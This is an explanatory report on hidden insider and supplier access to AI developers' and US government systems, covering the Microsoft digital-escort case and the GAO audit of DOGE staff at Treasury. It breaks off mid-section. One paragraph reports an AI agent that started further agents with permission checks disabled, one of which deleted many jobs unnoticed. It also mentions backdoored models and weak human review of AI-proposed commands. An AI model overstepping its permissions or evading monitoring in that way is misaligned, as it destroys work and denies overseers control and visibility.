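# Detecting hidden third-party access to AI developers' and governments' systems

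## What privileged access is and how it can be hidden

Hidden third-party access is powerful access to an organisation's computer systems that serves an outsider without the knowledge of the people responsible for checking. The outsider may be a foreign state, a rival company or a domestic group. Governments face the problem because employees, contractors and suppliers run the systems that hold tax records, benefit payments and military data. Companies that develop advanced AI face it too. Their most valuable asset is their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training that determine what it does. Anyone who copies the files containing these weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards.

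Privileged access lets its holder read, change or control a system beyond what an ordinary user can do. At a pensions agency that rents its computing from a cloud provider (a company that runs servers for others), a caseworker might open one pensioner's file at a time, with each opening recorded in a log she cannot alter. The administrator of the agency's whole cloud environment can create accounts, copy the entire database and switch off the logging. He can therefore reach far more data than the caseworker and, more importantly, control the evidence of who has accessed it. He could create an account with a dull name such as "backup-service-2", let it read everything and give the password to a friend, whose visits would then look like routine backups. If he also stopped the log for a night, the system would usually record when he stopped it, and then nothing until morning.

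The equivalent powers at an AI developer vary in level. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026), a guide for companies and regulators, distinguishes permission to send a model queries, permission to fine-tune it (train it further on new examples) and access to the weights themselves. It also recommends that developers count the people who can use the versions with reduced safety filters that companies keep for testing. Even permission to send queries can be privileged access when the public cannot use the model.

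### Four facts an overseer may lack

An overseer is anyone charged with checking access, from a security team to a court. Privileged access is hidden from an overseer who does not know any one of the following (the examples are invented):

- That the account exists. An administrator leaves the agency, and a login he once made for testing still works and appears on no list.
- Who really uses it. A contractor passes the interview and the background check, then lets a cousin abroad do the work on his login.
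- Which outside party it serves. An engineer at an AI company sends weekly notes on training methods to a start-up that has promised her shares.
- How far it reaches. A ministry believes that a consultant can read one payroll table, while her role allows her to change every payment.

Access is hidden from a particular overseer when that overseer doesn't know about it. An agency's IT department may know about an account that its inspector general has never heard of. Access can also be hidden without anyone lying. A forgotten test login counts as hidden access even if no one ever uses it again, because an outsider who found the password would gain its privileges.

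### How an outside party gets in

The most familiar route is an employee with outside ties. The organisation hired this person and has probably checked their past, but it does not know about the outside tie, such as a second job, a debt or a threatened relative. Delaney and colleagues list personal grievance, ideology, and espionage or sabotage for a foreign adversary among the possible motives. They add that even world-class vetting cannot remove the risk, since foreign agents are "difficult to catch".

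Seconded staff, by contrast, work inside one organisation while openly employed by another. But it is often unclear whose instructions they follow day to day, how much access they received on arrival, and whether anyone withdrew it when they left.

When the owner of a system contracts with a supplier, the supplier chooses who works on the system. The supplier may hire a subcontractor, which chooses its own workers. Each layer puts another employer between the owner and the person using the system, and the owner may have only that person's name and work email address on record.

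The remaining route does not depend on anyone having an account, so it would not appear on a list of authorised users. A supplier that keeps control over its product can push an update, change a setting remotely or end the service. If the product is an AI model, the supplier might also have trained it to have a concealed behaviour, such as a backdoor or a secret loyalty.

In each of these routes, the owner can properly authorise the access without knowing that it serves a third party. Whoever approves an account decides what it may do. The application form seldom includes a question about who else the applicant works for, and when it does, the approver relies on the applicant's own answer. For example, a supplier's technician may have a listed account, a real name and permissions that match her job, but also report to a foreign ministry. The overseer knows the first three facts but not the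 fourth, which matters most. Security tools that detect intruders by checking for wrong passwords or unfamiliar devices will not flag her.

### Who checks, and what they can see

No overseer sees everything, and those with the strongest legal powers usually stand furthest from the logs.

| Overseer | What it can see | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Security team | Accounts, logs, devices | Honest information about people's outside ties |
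| Board of a company | Summaries from management | Management's candour, staff who speak up |
| Inspector general (the internal watchdog of a US federal agency) | The agency's records and staff | Surviving logs, a reason to look |
| National auditor, in the US the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress | Records and interviews across many agencies | Agencies' cooperation, time |
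| Regulator | Whatever the law obliges a company to report | The company's own description of itself |
| Legislature | Testimony, documents it demands, letters from whistleblowers | Someone who comes forward |
| Court | Evidence that prosecutors or parties bring | An earlier suspicion |

Regulators still have limited information about privileged access at AI developers. According to Delaney and colleagues, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act tell developers to describe how they manage catastrophic risks from the internal use of their models, but set no minimum standard for the plan. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI goes further. Companies that sign it must protect against insider threats and describe all their security measures to the EU's AI Office, though this description is still the company's own account. The guide therefore recommends that developers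 send regulators approximate numbers of employees and contractors at each level of access. These numbers would go in a confidential annex, because a public account of the defences would also help a malicious insider.

Inside a company, detection depends heavily on staff. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary safety framework from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, lets employees report breaches of the policy anonymously. It commits Anthropic to updating the board on these reports every quarter and to sharing unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees. The board can therefore learn of breaches it would otherwise miss, but only those that an employee notices and recognises as breaches.

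### The basic controls

Five controls recur wherever organisations try to keep privileged access in hand.

An access register is the owner's list of who may use which privileged account, and why. An overseer can easily spot unlisted accounts by comparing the register with the accounts on the system. But the register is based on what people declared, so a borrowed identity or an undisclosed employer can go unnoticed for years.

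An audit log is a system's record of who signed in and what they did. It is most useful when the people it covers cannot edit it, which is one reason to copy logs to a central store. Anthropic's February 2026 *Risk Report* lists such a store, with automated searches for unusual patterns, among the company's protections for model weights. Keeping a log takes less work than reading it, and much of what organisations record is never read.

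Least privilege is the rule that people get only the access their task requires, and only for as long as the task requires it. In a log of changes to its policy, Anthropic (2026) describes an October 2024 plan to end standing access to model weights and instead grant temporary access with the fewest workable permissions. According to the February report, users of privileged cloud accounts must also sign in again every hour. Least privilege limits what a disloyal person can take and makes requests for more access visible, but it does not identify disloyal people.

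Two-person approval requires a second authorised person to consent to a sensitive action. Anthropic requires it for access to weights. Its weakness is that approval can become habitual. According to the February report, employees' review of commands that an AI system proposes to run appears weak even against simple disguises, probably because nearly every command is harmless and people stop looking closely. There is little reason to expect a manager who approves forty reasonable requests a week from colleagues to be more vigilant.

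Data-loss prevention software looks for sensitive data leaving an organisation and blocks or reports it. Anthropic uses a related measure, a cap on the speed of transfers out of sensitive environments, so that copying several terabytes of weights would take long enough for someone to notice. The cap would not noticeably delay copying a page of notes on a training method, and photographing a screen avoids both measures because it sends nothing through the network. The software also doesn't help against an insider who changes a system without taking anything from it.

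### Why nobody knows how common it is

The extent of hidden access is hard to estimate because only discovered cases can be counted. If investigators have found ten cases, the total is about twenty if existing checks catch half of all cases, but about a thousand if they catch one in a hundred. Calculating the share that checks catch requires knowing how many cases they missed. An organisation can plant test cases to see how many its security team finds, which is useful, but the result applies only to the kinds of cases the testers thought of.

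The known cases are also unlikely to be typical, because they disproportionately involve people who were careless, did visible damage or were reported. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes contractors at Anthropic's data-labelling suppliers who used models outside their assigned work for weeks, until an outside tip arrived. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a cybersecurity blog's reading of the company's latest risk report, describes an incident with no known outside party. An employee whose AI use Anthropic was not logging gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. The agent started further agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of these deleted many jobs. Anthropic learned of the unmonitored agents from the deletion. It is hard to see how Anthropic would have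 noticed them if they had only read files.

A report of zero cases is therefore ambiguous. A rising number is also ambiguous, because it may reflect more hidden access or a better search. Any search will also flag some innocent people. Delaney and colleagues ask developers to report how many individuals their insider-risk programmes flagged in a given period. Those counts would mostly show regulators how hard each developer is looking.

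### What developers say about insiders with a state behind them

Anthropic applies a set of safeguards called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) to models that could give meaningful help with the gravest kinds of misuse it plans for. The February report says that these safeguards aim to protect weights against most attackers, but not against "sophisticated insiders" or state programmes that specifically target Anthropic, including by compromising an insider. Defending against such actors, the report says, "requires security investments beyond what we've currently achieved".

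The word "sophisticated" is misleading, because Anthropic's definition covers anyone who has standing access to the systems that handle model weights or may request temporary access to them, regardless of their skill or whether they are paid by a foreign party. Even a junior engineer who is entitled to request access counts. The exclusion therefore covers almost exactly the people with privileged access to the company's most valuable asset. It is unclear from the definition whether they include a cloud supplier's technicians.

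The exclusion used to be narrower. According to Anthropic's change log, the policy explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" until May 2025, when a revised footnote, which Anthropic called a minor change, excluded both sophisticated insiders and state-compromised ones. The change was substantial for anyone worried about hidden access, because an insider no longer needed both great skill and a state sponsor to fall outside the standard.

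Such an insider would still face second-person approval, hourly sign-ins and transfer limits, which apply to everybody and may well stop a clumsy spy. Anthropic does not claim they would stop a capable one. According to rud.is, the August report kept this exclusion and added that no frontier AI developer currently meets the higher bar. That claim covers competitors whose internal controls Anthropic presumably cannot inspect. Anthropic also withheld caveats on six of the ten listed controls from the public version of the report, without identifying the six, so outsiders cannot easily judge how far to rely on the list.

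There is less evidence about other developers. Delaney and colleagues write that "even leading developers" admit they cannot yet defend against sophisticated insiders, but they cite only an Anthropic document for this. They also quote OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which says that safeguards need to be robust to malicious actors inside the company as well as outside. The quoted line does not show whether OpenAI meets this requirement.

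Anthropic's current policy, in force since July 2026, describes what safeguards would be enough once AI can automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams. Developers should then be able to argue that even malicious insiders with the highest level of access would gain no significant help towards catastrophic harm, and their controls should bind everyone, including the chief executive. Anthropic recommends this to the whole industry but says it cannot commit to it alone. Its own, more modest plan is to gather logs of all critical development work in one place and have AI systems search them for, among other things, worrying behaviour by staff. Because the full recommendation covers only catastrophic harm, a developer could meet it even if an engineer were quietly passing research notes to a foreign company.

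*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which drew on more than 20 industry leaders, officials and other experts, concludes that AI laboratories face threats from states that no single firm can handle. Its proposals include having governments share classified intelligence with the laboratories, vetting personnel for access to sensitive AI capabilities, and setting protocols for auditing AI companies' security. The paper discloses that several of its authors work for Irregular, a firm that sells such audits. The proposal to share intelligence owes little to that interest, and it addresses what an employer is worst placed to discover, which is that an engineer is working for a foreign service. A government may already know this when the company that gave her access does not.

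## Microsoft's China-based engineers and the Pentagon's cloud

For about a decade, Microsoft engineers in China helped to maintain cloud systems that hold some of the US Defense Department's most sensitive unclassified data. Senior Pentagon officials say they did not know this until July 2025, when ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, published an investigation. Microsoft had designed the arrangement to get round a Pentagon rule. It required no false identities or stolen passwords, and Microsoft had described part of it in documents that the Pentagon accepted.

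Under that rule, anyone who works with this data must be a US citizen, a US national or a permanent resident. The data is just below the classified level and includes material that directly supports military operations. But Microsoft maintains its cloud with a workforce spread across India, China, the European Union and elsewhere, and many of the people who knew how to repair its products did not qualify. Microsoft therefore used Americans with security clearances, known as "digital escorts", to enter the foreign engineers' commands.

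### How an escorted session worked

A typical repair went as follows:

1. A Microsoft cloud product needs support, and an engineer in China files an online ticket to take on the job.
2. An escort in the United States picks up the ticket.
3. The two meet on Microsoft Teams, where the engineer briefly describes the task, such as updating a firewall.
4. The engineer works out the fix and sends the escort the commands.
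5. The escort pastes them into the federal system.

The engineer never signs in, and the commands run under the escort's account, so a log that identifies only the account holder shows routine maintenance by an American with a clearance. Microsoft relied on this distinction in its defence, saying that its global workers "have no direct access to customer data or customer systems". The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), the Pentagon's IT agency, likewise said that the experts only offered guidance to authorised administrators. Both statements are consistent with who signed in. But if the escort pastes in commands without understanding them, the engineer has much the same power to change the system as if he had typed them himself.

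Insight Global, a contractor, had a team of about 50 escorts who handled hundreds of interactions a month with Microsoft's engineers in China. One escort at the company said anonymously, "We're trusting that what they're doing isn't malicious, but we really can't tell." The company's January 2025 job advertisement offered pay from $18 an hour, required a "secret" clearance, and listed some technical skills only as "nice to have". Many escorts had come from the military, where they had obtained the clearance. Insight Global says it evaluates candidates' technical abilities in interviews and trains the people it hires.

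Matthew Erickson, a former Microsoft engineer who worked on the escort system, said that if someone ran a script named "fix_servers.sh" that actually did something malicious, escorts "would have no idea". A script is a text file of commands that a computer carries out in order, and its author can give it any name. In a forty-line script, thirty-nine lines could restart stalled servers while the other downloaded and ran a second file from an address resembling one of Microsoft's. The servers would restart, so the repair would look like a success. To catch the extra line, the escort would have to know which commands the repair needed and which addresses Microsoft really uses. An experienced engineer might notice it, but someone who got the job because of a clearance probably wouldn't.

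Erickson was not very worried. He thought a hostile engineer could disrupt only a limited range of systems, and he saw no extra threat from colleagues in other countries. In his view, escorts were there mainly to keep engineers from seeing passwords, customer data and personal information. Someone with modest technical skills can reasonably do that, but judging commands is a different job. Erickson also acknowledged that an escort does not prevent bad acts and "just allows for there to be a recording and a witness". An escort who cannot read a script can later confirm that the engineer sent it but cannot explain what it did.

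The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which sets federal technical standards, had already recommended that people escorting uncleared or foreign maintenance staff during repairs on government premises be both cleared and "technically qualified". Microsoft required its escorts to be cleared but was much looser about their technical qualifications. Its system looked like two-person approval, but the escort had little basis for refusing.

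Microsoft had other controls, including an internal review called "Lockbox", in which an employee in the United States checked whether a request was safe. The company also cited automated code reviews. Pradeep Nair, a former vice president who said he helped develop the escort concept, pointed to training and to audit logs that could alert Microsoft or the government to a problem. He said that because the controls were strict, "residual risk is minimal".

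That may be right, but outsiders would struggle to check it. Microsoft declined to give specifics about Lockbox, so it is unclear whether the reviewers read the commands or only a description of the job. An audit log would preserve a harmful command, but somebody would still have to recognise it as harmful. The anonymous escort expected that a malicious update would eventually come to light, but had "no idea" whether that would happen before it did damage.

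Even with better escorts, engineers who repair a system would have learned how it is built, and those details are useful to an attacker. Chinese law gives officials broad authority to collect data. Jeremy Daum, a researcher at Yale Law School's Paul Tsai China Center, said that a Chinese citizen or company would find it difficult to resist a direct request. He also said that an intelligence service could put an officer into one of these jobs or press the existing staff for information, but he offered no evidence that either had happened.

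### What Microsoft wrote in its security plan

In a system security plan, a supplier describes how it will protect a government computer system. Officials read the plan and decide whether its measures are acceptable. They can easily miss a risk that the supplier leaves out.

In August 2025 ProPublica reported on a copy of the plan that Microsoft had submitted to DISA that February. The 125-page document has several paragraphs on escorts about two-thirds of the way through, under the heading "Escorted Access". Microsoft distinguished between workers who had passed background screening for Azure Government, its cloud platform for government customers, and workers who had not. It wrote that when "non-screened personnel" asked for access, a screened operator would provide "escorted access".

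An official could read this and picture an American engineer at Microsoft's headquarters whose background check was still pending. The plan does not mention China or foreign engineers, although the unscreened workers included foreign citizens in other countries. Microsoft also did not explain that the screened operator might be a staffing company's contractor rather than a Microsoft employee. DISA therefore lacked two facts it needed to judge the risk: who was giving the instructions and who was supervising them.

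Microsoft maintains that it disclosed the practice in the plan and that the government approved it. It had previously said that its security documents had contained similar wording for years. The company did not respond directly when asked about the omissions, but said that escorted sessions were "tightly monitored and supplemented by layers of security mitigations".

The claim of disclosure is partly right. The plan described the arrangement, using the word "escort", but nothing in it showed that some of the engineers were in China, which was the fact that mattered most to the Pentagon.

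John Sherman, the department's chief information officer under President Biden, called the episode a "case of not asking the perfect question to the vendor". He also said he probably should have known about the escorts. His explanation is plausible, but officials would have struggled to think of the right question unless they already suspected the answer.

### How the arrangement lasted a decade

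Indy Crowley, the Microsoft manager who dealt with federal officials about cloud security, told ProPublica that Defense Department officials asked at the start who would be "behind the curtain". They raised the possibility of Microsoft hiring US citizens to maintain the federal cloud. Crowley considered this too expensive and described escorts as "the path of least resistance". If his account is accurate, some officials understood the underlying problem in the mid-2010s. It is unclear whether they knew the solution would involve engineers in China. Microsoft did not respond to questions about his account.

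Crowley also argued more generally that foreign engineers should be as acceptable in the cloud as they are in other software. He once asked a federal official whether only US citizens had written the code in a product from another supplier, such as IBM, and the official could not be sure. This is a fair point, since governments run a lot of software that foreigners helped write. But a supplier can test a finished product for months before release, while a command in a live session takes effect at once, and the escort may be the only other person who has seen it.

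The official Crowley asked worked for the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, or FedRAMP. The government created FedRAMP in 2011 to vet cloud services against common standards, so that each agency would not have to repeat the work. In June 2016 Microsoft announced that FedRAMP had authorised it to handle some of the government's most sensitive unclassified data. Microsoft began using the escort system around the same time.

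Both FedRAMP and the Pentagon rely on outside assessors, whom the supplier hires and pays. Microsoft used Kratos for its initial authorisations and annual assessments afterwards. Microsoft told ProPublica that it had demonstrated the escort process to Kratos, but not directly to federal officials. Kratos did not answer questions about whether its assessors knew that unscreened personnel could include foreign workers. A former Microsoft employee said of the assessment process, "You're paying for the outcome you want," which Kratos "vehemently denies".

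The assessor's conflict of interest may not be the main explanation. Kratos says its work determines whether a supplier has documented its security controls accurately. Microsoft's passage about escorts could have passed that test because it was accurate, though incomplete. DISA then reviewed and accepted the plan.

Several people raised concerns. A former Microsoft employee who worked on cybersecurity strategy opposed the idea before the company adopted it. A project manager who helped hire the first escorts doubted that the pay would attract people able to do the job. The anonymous escort complained to Microsoft repeatedly, most recently in April 2025, and also raised the matter with Insight Global's lawyers. Microsoft thanked the escort, and Insight Global said it would take the concerns under advisement.

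In 2024 Tom Schiller, a former Insight Global contractor, reported his concerns to a Defense Department hotline and wrote to several members of Congress. DISA's inspector general interviewed him and three other people connected to the company. The office closed the case in August 2024, eleven months before the story became public. It wrote that DISA's management was better placed to handle the matter, and passed the information on. A year later, a DISA spokesperson still could not find anyone who had heard of digital escorts.

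Schiller was a hard source to assess. He called the practice a "CYBER 9-11" and believed that Microsoft was collaborating with the Chinese government, but ProPublica found no proof of this. It is not known whether such claims influenced the inspector general. But his description of how escorts worked was correct, and an investigator could have checked it without accepting his theory about Microsoft's motives.

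The Cyber Safety Review Board, a federal panel that investigated major hacks, had an earlier opportunity to raise the use of escorts. It examined a 2023 attack in which Chinese hackers took about 60,000 State Department emails, and it blamed security lapses at Microsoft, but its published report did not mention escorts. Sherman and Harry Coker, a former senior intelligence official, both sat on the board, and neither could recall a discussion of the escorts.

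### How a reporter found it

According to the Online Journalism Awards' *Zero Trust*, ProPublica's investigation began in late 2024, when a source told reporter Renee Dudley that Microsoft was routing support through China to save money, a claim she found hard to believe.

ProPublica's later account of Dudley's reporting shows how much of the evidence was public. She came across a comment by Schiller on LinkedIn, and he described the escort system to her. She then found a job advertisement from Insight Global that closely matched his description. A colleague searched LinkedIn profiles for Insight Global workers and the words "digital escort" and compiled a list of more than 100 people, and one current escort agreed to talk. The colleague also searched the US patent database for "Microsoft" and "escort" and found several patents that named their inventors, some of whom explained how the arrangement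 had come about.

Microsoft's press office confirmed that the programme existed, but DISA's spokesperson asked more than three dozen people and reported that "literally no one seems to know anything about this". Microsoft then identified the security plan as the relevant document, and Dudley suggested that DISA search it for the word "escort". DISA acknowledged the practice a few days later.

The programme's existence is well established, since both Microsoft and the Pentagon confirmed it. The evidence about the escorts' abilities is weaker and comes mainly from the anonymous escort, the job advertisement and several former insiders. These sources broadly agree, but nobody has published a test of how often escorts could recognise a harmful command.

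### The same practice at civilian agencies

A week after the first story, ProPublica reported that Microsoft had also used engineers in China to maintain its Government Community Cloud, or GCC. Parts of the Justice, Treasury, Commerce and Education departments used this service, as did parts of the Environmental Protection Agency. The Justice Department's Antitrust Division used it to support criminal and civil investigations.

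FedRAMP had approved GCC for data whose loss would have a "serious" effect, one level below the "severe or catastrophic" harm at stake in the Pentagon's systems. Microsoft confirmed it used escorts for GCC too. It said it had disclosed details during the FedRAMP process, but would not say whether it had specifically mentioned China. Amazon and Oracle said they did not use staff in China for federal customers, and Google said its staff on sensitive systems met the government's location and citizenship requirements.

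The review of GCC High, a more secure Microsoft service, is the best evidence of how the practice could survive close scrutiny. FedRAMP started the review in April 2020. According to an investigation that ProPublica published in March 2026, reviewers spent 480 hours on it and held 18 detailed technical sessions with Microsoft. They wanted diagrams showing where the service encrypts data as it moves between servers. FedRAMP ended the review in October 2023 without getting them, and a new director restarted it in 2024. The second team managed to examine only two of the many services in GCC High and reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture".

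FedRAMP authorised GCC High anyway on 26 December 2024, largely because agencies were already using it. Microsoft says it supplied "comprehensive documentation" and that FedRAMP never gave it the feedback about a lack of confidence.

The Justice Department, which had adopted Microsoft's GCC High cloud by early 2020, barred non-citizens from helping to maintain its IT systems without a waiver. Yet a department employee said that officials there learned of Microsoft's engineers in China from ProPublica's reporting. A Microsoft spokesperson acknowledged that the written security plan for the department did not mention foreign engineers, but said that the company had told Justice officials about them before 2020. Both accounts could be true if the officials Microsoft told had left or forgotten, because the plan contained no record of the engineers for their successors to find.

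FedRAMP, which has roughly two dozen employees left, is now less likely to notice such an omission. The agency that houses it says the programme's role is to make sure agencies have enough information to judge the risk themselves, not to decide whether a cloud service is secure enough. Agencies often lack the staff for a thorough review, so they depend on what the supplier chose to write.

### The Pentagon's response and the ban

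Three days after the first story made the practice public, Microsoft announced that engineers in China would no longer support the Defense Department's cloud, ProPublica reported. Earlier that day, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had written that foreign engineers "from any country" should never maintain or access the department's systems. Microsoft later extended the change to its other government customers.

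In late August Hegseth announced that the department had sent Microsoft a formal letter of concern about a "breach of trust". The department did not publish the letter. ProPublica noted that such a letter is less serious than a "cure notice", which can lead to the end of a contract. Hegseth also required a third-party audit of the escort programme, including "the code and submissions by Chinese nationals", according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon terminates use of China-based engineers to support cloud systems*. A separate investigation would examine whether the engineers had harmed the department's systems.

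In September 2025 the department revised its security requirements for cloud suppliers, and the new policy was narrower than Hegseth's first statement. ProPublica reported that people from "non-adversarial countries" may still work on the department's systems under escort, but the escort must be technically qualified in the system concerned. Suppliers must also keep logs that identify the escort and the escorted worker, and that record the worker's country of origin and the commands run. An overseer can then compare the list of accounts with a record of who gave the instructions.

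Congress put the ban on adversary countries into law. The White House's *Congressional Bill S. 1071 Signed into Law* (2025) gives 18 December 2025 as the date on which the President signed the annual defence act. The ban is in section 1692. GovWin IQ's *Cloud Computing Provisions in the FY 2026 NDAA* (2025), a market analysis for government contractors, and ProPublica's report on the new law set out its main terms:

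- It covers citizens of China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and other countries that the United States designates as adversaries.
- They may not maintain, administer, operate or use the Defense Department's cloud systems, receive information from them, or have any other direct or indirect access.
- The prohibition applies even if a US citizen supervises the person.
- The department must review its existing cloud contracts for violations.
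- The defence secretary had to brief the congressional defence committees by 1 June 2026, and must do so annually for three years after that, covering security incidents and how well the controls work.

The terms on indirect access and supervision rule out the escort arrangement for these countries. The ban on receiving information also covers what engineers learn while making repairs. An earlier version, which Representative Stefanik offered in *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–8* (2025), was broader. It targeted people who were not citizens of the United States or allied countries, and it explicitly listed system configurations, network architecture and access logs among the information to protect.

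ProPublica describes the enacted ban as applying to people "based in" the listed countries, while GovWin IQ describes it as applying to their citizens. Under a citizenship test, the ban would bar a Chinese citizen who lives permanently in Seattle from working on the Pentagon's cloud, but not a Canadian in Shanghai, who may be more exposed to pressure from Chinese officials.

Enforcement also depends on suppliers knowing who works for them. GovWin IQ advises contractors to verify the citizenship of all staff on these contracts and to prepare for audits of their subcontractors. The department will still start from information the supplier provides, as it did with the security plan.

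### Whether anyone misused the access

Nobody has publicly shown that an engineer in China used the escort system to steal data, plant malicious code or damage a federal system, and it is unknown whether any access served the Chinese state. Coker speculated that the system might explain some of the attacks on the United States in recent years. The practice did create an opportunity for espionage, and the officials responsible did not notice the practice.

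No results from the Pentagon's investigation or the audit appear to have become public by early October 2026. In December 2025 the Pentagon did not respond when ProPublica asked about the status of both. In July 2026 ProPublica reported that the department said it could not comment on whether its investigation had found anything. The lack of public results is weak evidence either way, because the Pentagon might withhold a serious finding for security reasons or see little need to announce that it had found nothing.

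A thorough audit would be a large task. If Insight Global's team handled 200 sessions a month with engineers in China, a cautious reading of "hundreds", it would have entered commands in about 2,400 sessions a year. At least one other staffing company also supplied escorts. Auditors would need engineers who could tell what each script had done. Where an old log identifies only the escort, they would also have to match the commands to the original ticket to learn who wrote them, if Microsoft kept the tickets.

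## The audit of DOGE staff at the US Treasury

Staff from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting and technology programme, gained access to the Treasury's payment systems in late January 2025. Unlike Microsoft's escorts, they were in the news within days, but the public, Congress and to some extent the Treasury itself did not know how far their access extended. GAO's *Department of Government Efficiency* (2026) answered most of that question fifteen months later. It shows how an overseer can reconstruct privileged access after the event, and where the reconstruction fails.

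### What the payment systems do

The Treasury's Bureau of the Fiscal Service pays most of the federal government's bills, including tax refunds, benefits, salaries and suppliers' invoices. The Treasury Office of Inspector General, the department's internal watchdog, reports in *Fiscal Service's Sensitive Payment Systems' Controls are Generally Adequate but Weaknesses* (2026) that the bureau made nearly 1.3 billion payments for more than 250 federal bodies in the 2025 financial year. These payments totalled over $6 trillion and made up more than 88% of all federal payments.

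A typical payment passes through three systems. At the agency that owes the money, one employee enters a batch of payments in the Secure Payment System and a second certifies it. The Payment Automation Manager checks the batch and prepares it for the Federal Reserve, which handles the transfers. The Central Accounting Reporting System then gathers the figures for the government's accounts.

Anyone who can read the first two systems can see whom the government pays and how much. Someone who can also change data in the Secure Payment System could alter the amount of a payment. The rule that two employees must handle each batch might not prevent this, because someone editing the database directly may bypass that step.

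### Who the staff were

The legal basis for the DOGE staff's presence at the Treasury was Executive Order 14158, which President Trump signed on 20 January 2025. According to GAO, the order renamed an existing White House technology unit the US DOGE Service and required every agency to set up a DOGE team to work with it. Agency heads had to give the Service "full and prompt access" to all unclassified records and IT systems.

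Two members of the Treasury's DOGE team, whom GAO calls employee A and employee B, received access to the payment systems. The Treasury appointed them using a power to create temporary posts after a change of administration. Their two approved projects were to find improvements in the payment process and to flag foreign-aid payments for the State Department to review. Employee A stayed until June 2025. Employee B started on 21 January and resigned on 6 February.

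Both were embedded staff, since they worked for the Treasury while belonging to a programme led from the White House. Their tie to the programme was public. The audit examined whether they and the bureau followed the security rules. It did not investigate whether anyone outside the government benefited from their access.

### How GAO designed the audit

Warren and Wyden, two Democratic senators who later wrote to the Treasury about the findings, asked GAO for a review on 4 February 2025, and it agreed eight days later (Warren and Wyden, 2026). The review covered 20 January to 11 April 2025. The end date came from a lawsuit in which a court barred the DOGE team from the payment systems on 8 February and partly lifted the ban on 11 April.

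GAO compared three kinds of record:

1. What managers approved. The auditors read the service tickets in which someone requests access and a supervisor agrees to it.
2. What the employee received. They inspected the accounts on each system, the roles attached to them and the powers that each role carried.
3. What the employee did. They read the accounts' audit logs and the bureau's forensic examination of employee B's laptop.

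If an account has more permissions than its ticket allowed, someone has made a mistake or bypassed the process. The logs then show whether the account holder used the extra permissions. The auditors also interviewed officials and read sworn statements from the lawsuits. Neither DOGE employee responded when the auditors tried to contact them.

To judge the bureau's safeguards, GAO chose 15 controls from the federal government's standard security catalogue. It dropped one, on working from other sites, because the bureau could not show whether employee B had done so. The other 14 fell into four areas, and GAO rated each one:

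| Area | What the bureau should do | Result for each control | Rating for the area |
|---|---|---|---|
| System access (5 controls) | Screen and train staff, get signed rules, grant only approved access, handle departures properly | 4 partly implemented, 1 not implemented | Partially implemented |
| System integrity (2) | Allow only authorised software, assess changes before staff make them | 1 fully implemented, 1 not applicable | Fully implemented |
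| Confidentiality (4) | Control storage devices, encrypt laptops, encrypt outgoing data, prevent data theft | 2 fully implemented, 2 partly implemented | Substantially implemented |
| Monitoring (3) | Collect logs, review logs, detect unauthorised use | 2 fully implemented, 1 partly implemented | Substantially implemented |

The audit's headline result was that the bureau had fully implemented five of the 14 controls. This slightly understates its compliance, because one of the 14 did not apply. The ratings for whole areas are more generous. The audit rated confidentiality "substantially implemented", which means that the bureau satisfied at least two-thirds of the area's controls, yet it had fully implemented only two of the four. The ratings are consistent with this definition if a partly implemented control counts as half, which gives three out of four, or 75%. On the same basis, the bureau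 scores 40% for system access, where it had not fully implemented any of the controls. Anyone using such an audit should therefore read the ratings for individual controls.

### What employee B could see and change

Employee B could view, copy and print data in all three payment systems. According to GAO, this access began on 3 February for the accounting system and on 31 January for the other two. The employee could also read the source code of the Secure Payment System, the Payment Automation Manager and a system that recipients use to draw down grants. A skilled reader can learn from source code how a system checks payments and where those checks might be weak, though the code doesn't reveal anyone's payments. The bureau removed all this access on the day employee B resigned.

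From 31 January to 1 February, employee B's account could also create, modify and delete data in the Secure Payment System. Treasury officials said that an administrator had granted this access after misreading the request. The ticket had switched between "read-only" and "read/write" several times. But according to a footnote in GAO's report, the last entry before approval was "read/write", so the administrator may have done what the ticket asked, in which case the request and its approval were also at fault.

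GAO found no evidence that employee B changed any data. Officials said the employee did not receive a login for the system until 5 February, during a guided walkthrough, four days after the bureau had corrected the account. They also believed that employee B never knew about the extra access.

Some safeguards worked. The laptop blocked unauthorised software and recorded what its user did. When employee B plugged in a removable storage device, the laptop prevented access to it. GAO could not determine what the device was for, and connecting one did not in itself break the rules.

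### The access controls that failed

The bureau fell short on all five controls over who gets access and on what terms. According to GAO, the failures were as follows:

- **Screening.** The bureau should have decided how much of a background check a person must pass before seeing all federal payment data. The Treasury classed employee B's post as one whose holder could do "inestimable damage" to national security. It checked fingerprints and a questionnaire, and granted an interim secret clearance one day after the appointment. The full investigation was still to come, and no bureau policy said whether access had to wait for it.
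- **Training.** Employee B should have learned how to protect payment data before receiving any. Officials held a briefing but had no record of the topics. They argued that the employee had not needed to finish the formal course because staff have 60 days to complete it. Under that deadline, a person can use the most sensitive systems for weeks and leave untrained.
- **Signed rules.** Every user should sign the bureau's security rules first, so that the bureau can hold them to account. Security officials saw that employee B had a bureau laptop and assumed that a signature had preceded it, as it does for the bureau's own staff. When they discovered the omission they asked for a signature, but employee B resigned the same day.
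- **Access as approved.** Someone should have compared the new account with the approved request before anyone could use it. The bureau had no process for this, though staff corrected the power to change data within a day.
- **Departure.** An exit interview should remind people that they must still protect what they have seen, and they should sign to confirm it. The bureau closed the accounts on time but held no interview. It considered this the Treasury's job, and the Treasury agreed but did not hold one either. Nobody followed up by phone or post.

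The signature and the interview were both missing because Employee B used the bureau's systems but worked for the Treasury, and the bureau had designed its checks around its own employees. When an organisation hosts another employer's staff, each employer can easily end up relying on the other to do the checks.

### Why the data-loss tool missed the email

The remaining failures concern a single email. GAO traced it in four steps:

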